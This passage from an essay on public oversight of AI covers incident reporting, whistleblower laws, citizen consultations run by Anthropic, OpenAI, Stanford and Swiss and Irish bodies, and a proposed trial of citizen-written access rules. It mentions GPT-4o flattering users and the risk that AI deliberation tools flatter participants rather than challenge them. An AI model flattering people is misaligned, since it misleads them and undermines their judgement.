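Dai and colleagues also propose letting anyone who interacts with an AI system report problems to an organisation that looks for patterns in the reports. The United States already does this with side effects of vaccines. One complaint proves little, but a cluster of similar ones would trigger an investigation or the withdrawal of an update. Social media served the same purpose for GPT-4o because its flattery was funny, alarming and easy to show in a screenshot. Posts about a model that gave slightly worse advice to people with a rare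 illness would not spread in the same way.

The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. An outside body would be by far the best choice for a restricted model, because partners could report faults without risking their access. It would still receive no reports about models that never leave the company.

For those, the public depends largely on employees. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained and inform their directors every quarter. If a Californian employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. New York's law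 has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The EU's Code expects its signatories to protect whistleblowers.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds something alarming may have to rely on more general employment law. The protections also cover only reports to government authorities, superiors and colleagues who can investigate. The new whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would not have protected the people at Anthropic and OpenAI who anonymously told a journalist about unreleased models that were hard to contain.

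## What the public decides when it is asked

Published reports and whistleblowers can reveal what a developer is doing, but they don't show how well ordinary citizens would decide what the developer should do. Since 2023, companies, universities and civic groups have consulted thousands of people about AI. The table lists the main consultations, all of which were advisory.

| Exercise | Organisers | Participants | Subject |
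|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region | Rules for a chatbot |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | OpenAI, through ten outside teams | At least 500 people planned for each team | Rules for AI systems |
| Irish citizens' jury, late 2024 | IPPOSI, which brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry | 24 people, chosen to represent the population | AI in healthcare |
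| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | How a model should answer sensitive questions |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries, over seven rounds | How people use AI and whether they trust it |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | Stanford University | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI law |
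| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Stanford University and six companies | 503 people in nationally representative samples from the United States and India | How AI agents should behave |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | EPFL, a technical university, and the University of Geneva | 40 people, drawn by lot from volunteers | National AI policy |

### Rules for how a model behaves

The best documented of these exercises is Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without this familiarity had submitted confused statements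 during a pilot. This made the results more usable, but it excluded people who have paid little attention to AI and may still be affected by it.

After removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, the organisers had 275 statements. To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike and found two. It then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

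consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be kept. If 86% of both groups agree, the score is 0.74 and the statement is kept. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.665 and the statement is dropped, although about 86% of all participants support it. The researchers chose this threshold because it left 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles for Claude.

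The formula keeps a majority from imposing its view on a minority, but only by dropping the questions that divide people. A statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty first. A chatbot can work without a rule on that, but someone deciding whether hospitals or banks get a scarce model first has to choose even when people disagree.

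About half of the ideas on the public's list also appeared on Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in which list they followed. The public's model was just as good at language and mathematics and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also slightly less likely to give the answers that Americans of any political leaning give in opinion polls, probably because it declined to take sides more often. This may mean that people want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are.

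The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each for experiments that its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) described as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". The follow-up, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, got American participants to agree on guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

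In 2025 OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write rules. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably affected its rankings, so the 80% is not a clean measure of public support for the Model Spec.

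Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant.

The Global Dialogues are closer to a regular survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes rounds held every other month through an AI-assisted interface that also collects people's reasons. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the round on AI agents, nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries were asked how to share the wealth that AI creates.

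A round with about 1,000 people from some 70 countries averages 14 people per country, so it can indicate global opinion but not opinion in a single country such as Kenya. The organisers also have ties to AI companies. They ran the 2023 exercise with Anthropic, and OpenAI Forum hosted the awards for a competition based on the Dialogues, with an OpenAI scientist among the judges. These ties are a reason to want other groups to repeat the results, though they don't make the results wrong.

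Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum gave participants more help in forming an opinion by having them read balanced briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which run the restricted-access programmes or the strongest closed models, did not.

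### Assemblies and juries

The Swiss assembly dealt with national policy, and its organisers published unusually full details of how they chose its members. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted draw partly corrected these imbalances, reducing the share with a university-level education from 49% among the volunteers to 38% among the final 40 members. It could not correct for the absence of the roughly nine in ten people who never replied.

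Over two weekends, the members heard from experts and two MPs, chose five issues and voted on proposals for each. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. They also wanted limits on what AI systems can decide on their own. The organisers call the proposals a "working basis" for further debate, so neither parliament nor the government has to respond to them.

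One proposal shows why it matters who runs an assembly. The members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, which had organised the assembly, among the possible recipients. An EPFL professor had also given the introductory talk. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have wanted the funding anyway. But an AI company that organised an assembly on access to its own models would have a similar conflict of interest, with far more money at stake.

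The Irish jury had a narrower subject, AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should always work alongside people, and called for strong legislation. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a larger, national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, RTÉ reported. In June 2026 the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

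In spring 2026, 99 people met for a day in Edinburgh to discuss AI skills, health data and democratic oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the meeting a stakeholder assembly. The participants recommended, among other things, holding a citizens' assembly.

### Who may use a model

Exercises on who should get access to a powerful model are rare, and none of the exercises in the table included that question. Yet advocates of public authority want citizens to have a say on this question more than on any other.

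In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, a member of the public raised the question of restricting access unprompted, proposing that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". The moderators removed the statement before it could count towards the result. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* cites the removal as a judgement call on which reasonable people could disagree. The decision made sense for the exercise's purpose, since a principle for choosing between two chatbot replies cannot determine who has an account. However, because the statement was removed, nobody knows how many of the thousand participants would have supported the rule.

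OpenAI limited its grants in the same way. It wrote in 2023 that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but restricted the teams to questions about model behaviour, because it could test and compare different versions of it. Rules for giving hospitals access to a restricted model are harder to test than styles of answer, and a mistake in them would matter more.

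The Swiss assembly came closest to the subject. One of its five issues was to "democratize access to AI", by which members meant training, public information and help for people who might otherwise be left behind. In Seger and colleagues' terms, this is democratising use. Members didn't discuss whether public access to some models should be restricted.

Landemore (2026) would ask citizens how fast frontier AI should develop, a much larger question. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose putting it to a global assembly independent of companies and governments. They think the situation is closer to a "stag hunt" and reject the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, and each prefers a share of it to a hare caught alone. A hunter settles for the hare only after losing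 faith in the others.

If Landemore and Tang are right, companies and countries would slow down without being forced once they trusted their rivals to do the same. Outside evaluators could supply some of that trust, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would believe evaluators the companies had brought in. It might find an assembly more credible. Their argument depends on Washington and Beijing preferring a shared slowdown to a lead, and neither government has shown that it does.

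### How the question changes the answer

Surveys reach more people than assemblies do, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. When the 734 respondents to the Swiss questionnaire were asked to agree or disagree that public authorities should strictly regulate the development of AI, 70% agreed and 12% disagreed. When they were asked to name who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, only 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, 6% chose technology companies, and 27% didn't know.

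Their fears also differ from their priorities. Asked about a list of possible problems, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. When they could pick only two priorities for Swiss policy, 68% chose privacy, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about one in ten chose fair access. A journalist could accurately report either that most of these people worry about uncontrollable AI or that most would put other things first.

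Single questions are also misleading when people have mixed feelings. In a June 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%), so some of them must be both.

Legislators can't tell from general support for regulation whether people want limits on open weights, government tests before release or slower development. The Swiss researchers didn't ask about any of these. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged in the United States, but it is still unclear what kind people want and from whom. He thinks polls can give only broad indications.

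Answers to questions about access would be especially sensitive to wording. A person could consistently answer yes to "Should the government be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI models?" and no to "Should the government decide which companies may use the best AI models?" The first question mentions a danger and the second a power, but both describe something the US government did in June 2026. "Should anyone be free to download and change a powerful AI model?" might get a different answer if the question added that some hospitals use such models to protect their patients' data. Pollsters can measure these effects by giving different wordings to randomly chosen halves of a sample. Without that comparison, a large majority for or against open weights may reflect the wording more than people's views.

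### Whether deliberation changes minds

Citizens' assemblies rest on the idea that people judge better after learning about a subject and hearing from those who disagree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which participants learned facts, changed their views in response to evidence and felt less hostile towards political opponents, in some cases for a long time. People also seem more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. The authors argue for more deliberation, and most of these studies concern subjects other than AI.

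The evidence on AI itself is weaker. Members of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view of AI after the four days, and the change was statistically significant. But the organisers describe no control group, and members were reporting their own change in opinion after two weekends with AI researchers. Many of OpenAI's teams also found that opinions about AI changed often, even from one day to the next. If views change that much on their own, comparing them before and after a meeting cannot show whether the meeting changed them.

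Stanford's deliberation on the Colorado law had a better design. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that researchers compared the participants with control groups of 273 people across the country and 67 in Colorado. If participants and controls change their minds by the same amount, the cause is probably something in the news rather than the deliberation. However, the law covers automated decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, not general-purpose models.

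AI tools might let far more people deliberate. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, because facilitators, venues and pay are expensive. Software can summarise thousands of comments, translate them and point out where people agree. But it can also leave out minority views or flatter people instead of challenging them. One of OpenAI's teams, working in the Philippines, found that speech recognition worked poorly for languages such as Tagalog, so the tool worked worst for people organisers already find hard to reach.

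In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, a researcher who read participants' comments realised that they would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. The researcher's method was slower and would not work for a very large group, where organisers would most want to use the automated one.

People may also trust AI tools too readily. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people who knew little about two AI bills explored them with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Participants asked sensible questions about what the bills covered and who would enforce them. They took the citations as a sign of reliability but rarely opened them. An assembly that relied on such an assistant could therefore repeat its mistakes, though a human expert's mistakes can mislead an assembly too. Members of the Swiss assembly chose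 to deliberate without AI.

### The charge of market research

The Odyssean Institute calls OpenAI's 2023 programme "market research masquerading as a public good". It points out that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models, and that the company later took a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. It also criticises Anthropic's exercise, taking statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that the organisers had not explained the task or the limits of language models well enough. The institute promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, so it is criticising competitors.

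Some of the organisers' statements support the charge. Stanford writes that its forum helps companies develop "products that are responsive to public opinion", and a Meta vice-president praised it for making agents responsive to the people who use them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of work the company was already doing. Anthropic's largest consultation by number of participants looks even more like customer research. IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, whether they were getting it and what they feared.

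Anthropic said it ran the 2023 exercise because its staff had an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values. OpenAI has said its experiments are meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and presents public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, by researchers who worked on an earlier forum with Meta, argues that ordinary people's concerns may otherwise lose out to competition and profit.

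Both companies also published their data and listed the weaknesses of their methods, which market researchers seldom do. OpenAI, for example, admitted that a partly automated process might not seem legitimate enough. Critics could examine Anthropic's removal of the rule about criminal records only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

The charge is therefore unfair to the research but largely right about who holds power. In each company's exercise, the company chose the subject and decided what to do with the result. None gave participants a say in whether to release a model, who gets access to it or how fast to build the next one, the decisions that cost a company money. OpenAI changed its Model Spec and Anthropic added a principle, so the public had some influence on how models behave, but it did not have control because it could not require the companies to act on its answers.

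### A trial of citizens' rules for access

Nobody has tested whether citizens can set good rules for access, but a trial would be feasible. Suppose a developer has room for 100 more organisations in a restricted cybersecurity programme. An independent university could recruit 720 people by lot, paying them enough that carers and shift workers can take part. It would randomly assign 480 to 24 panels of 20. The other 240 would be a control group, answering the same questions at home without discussion.

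Each panel would spend four days writing rules on which organisations qualify, whose applications come first, what a refused applicant can do and when access should widen. The developer's staff and a group of security experts would write rules for the same 100 places. Assessors who didn't know who had written the rules would then apply each set to 300 invented applications. Some would come from impostors with convincing paperwork, and others from honest applicants without the usual credentials, such as a Kenyan hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Invented cases are necessary because real misuse is too rare and too well hidden to use for comparing the rules.

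All the panels would hear from both sides, but a supporter of access limits would write the main briefing for half of them, and a supporter of open weights would write it for the other half. Half of the panels in each group would use AI to summarise their discussions. The researchers could then see whether the briefing or the AI summaries had affected the panels' rules. Because members of a panel influence one another, the trial would have 24 independent results, one per panel, rather than 480, so it could detect only large effects.

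Admitting an impostor is a mistake no matter who makes the rules, so the researchers could count the impostors admitted. No experiment can show whether a hospital in Nairobi should come before a bank in Ohio, so for questions like that they would check whether separate panels reached similar answers, whether members still agreed with their own rules three months later, and how the rules treated groups that had no members on the panels. They could also show the rules to other members of the public, telling some that citizens wrote the rules and others that the company did, and compare how many people in each group accepted them.

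Before the panels met, the developer would have to commit to filling half of the places for six months under the rules of one panel chosen by lot, and the other half under its own rules. A regulator could block an applicant only on security grounds published in advance. Every panel would know that its rules might take effect, which gives members a reason to take the work seriously and answers the complaint that participation is only advisory.

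Citizens would have done well if their rules let in no more impostors than the developer's rules, if the panels broadly agreed with one another, and if the rules varied little with who wrote the briefing. If the rules mostly followed the briefing, its author would be setting access policy, and the developer's critics would have to look for another way to achieve public control.
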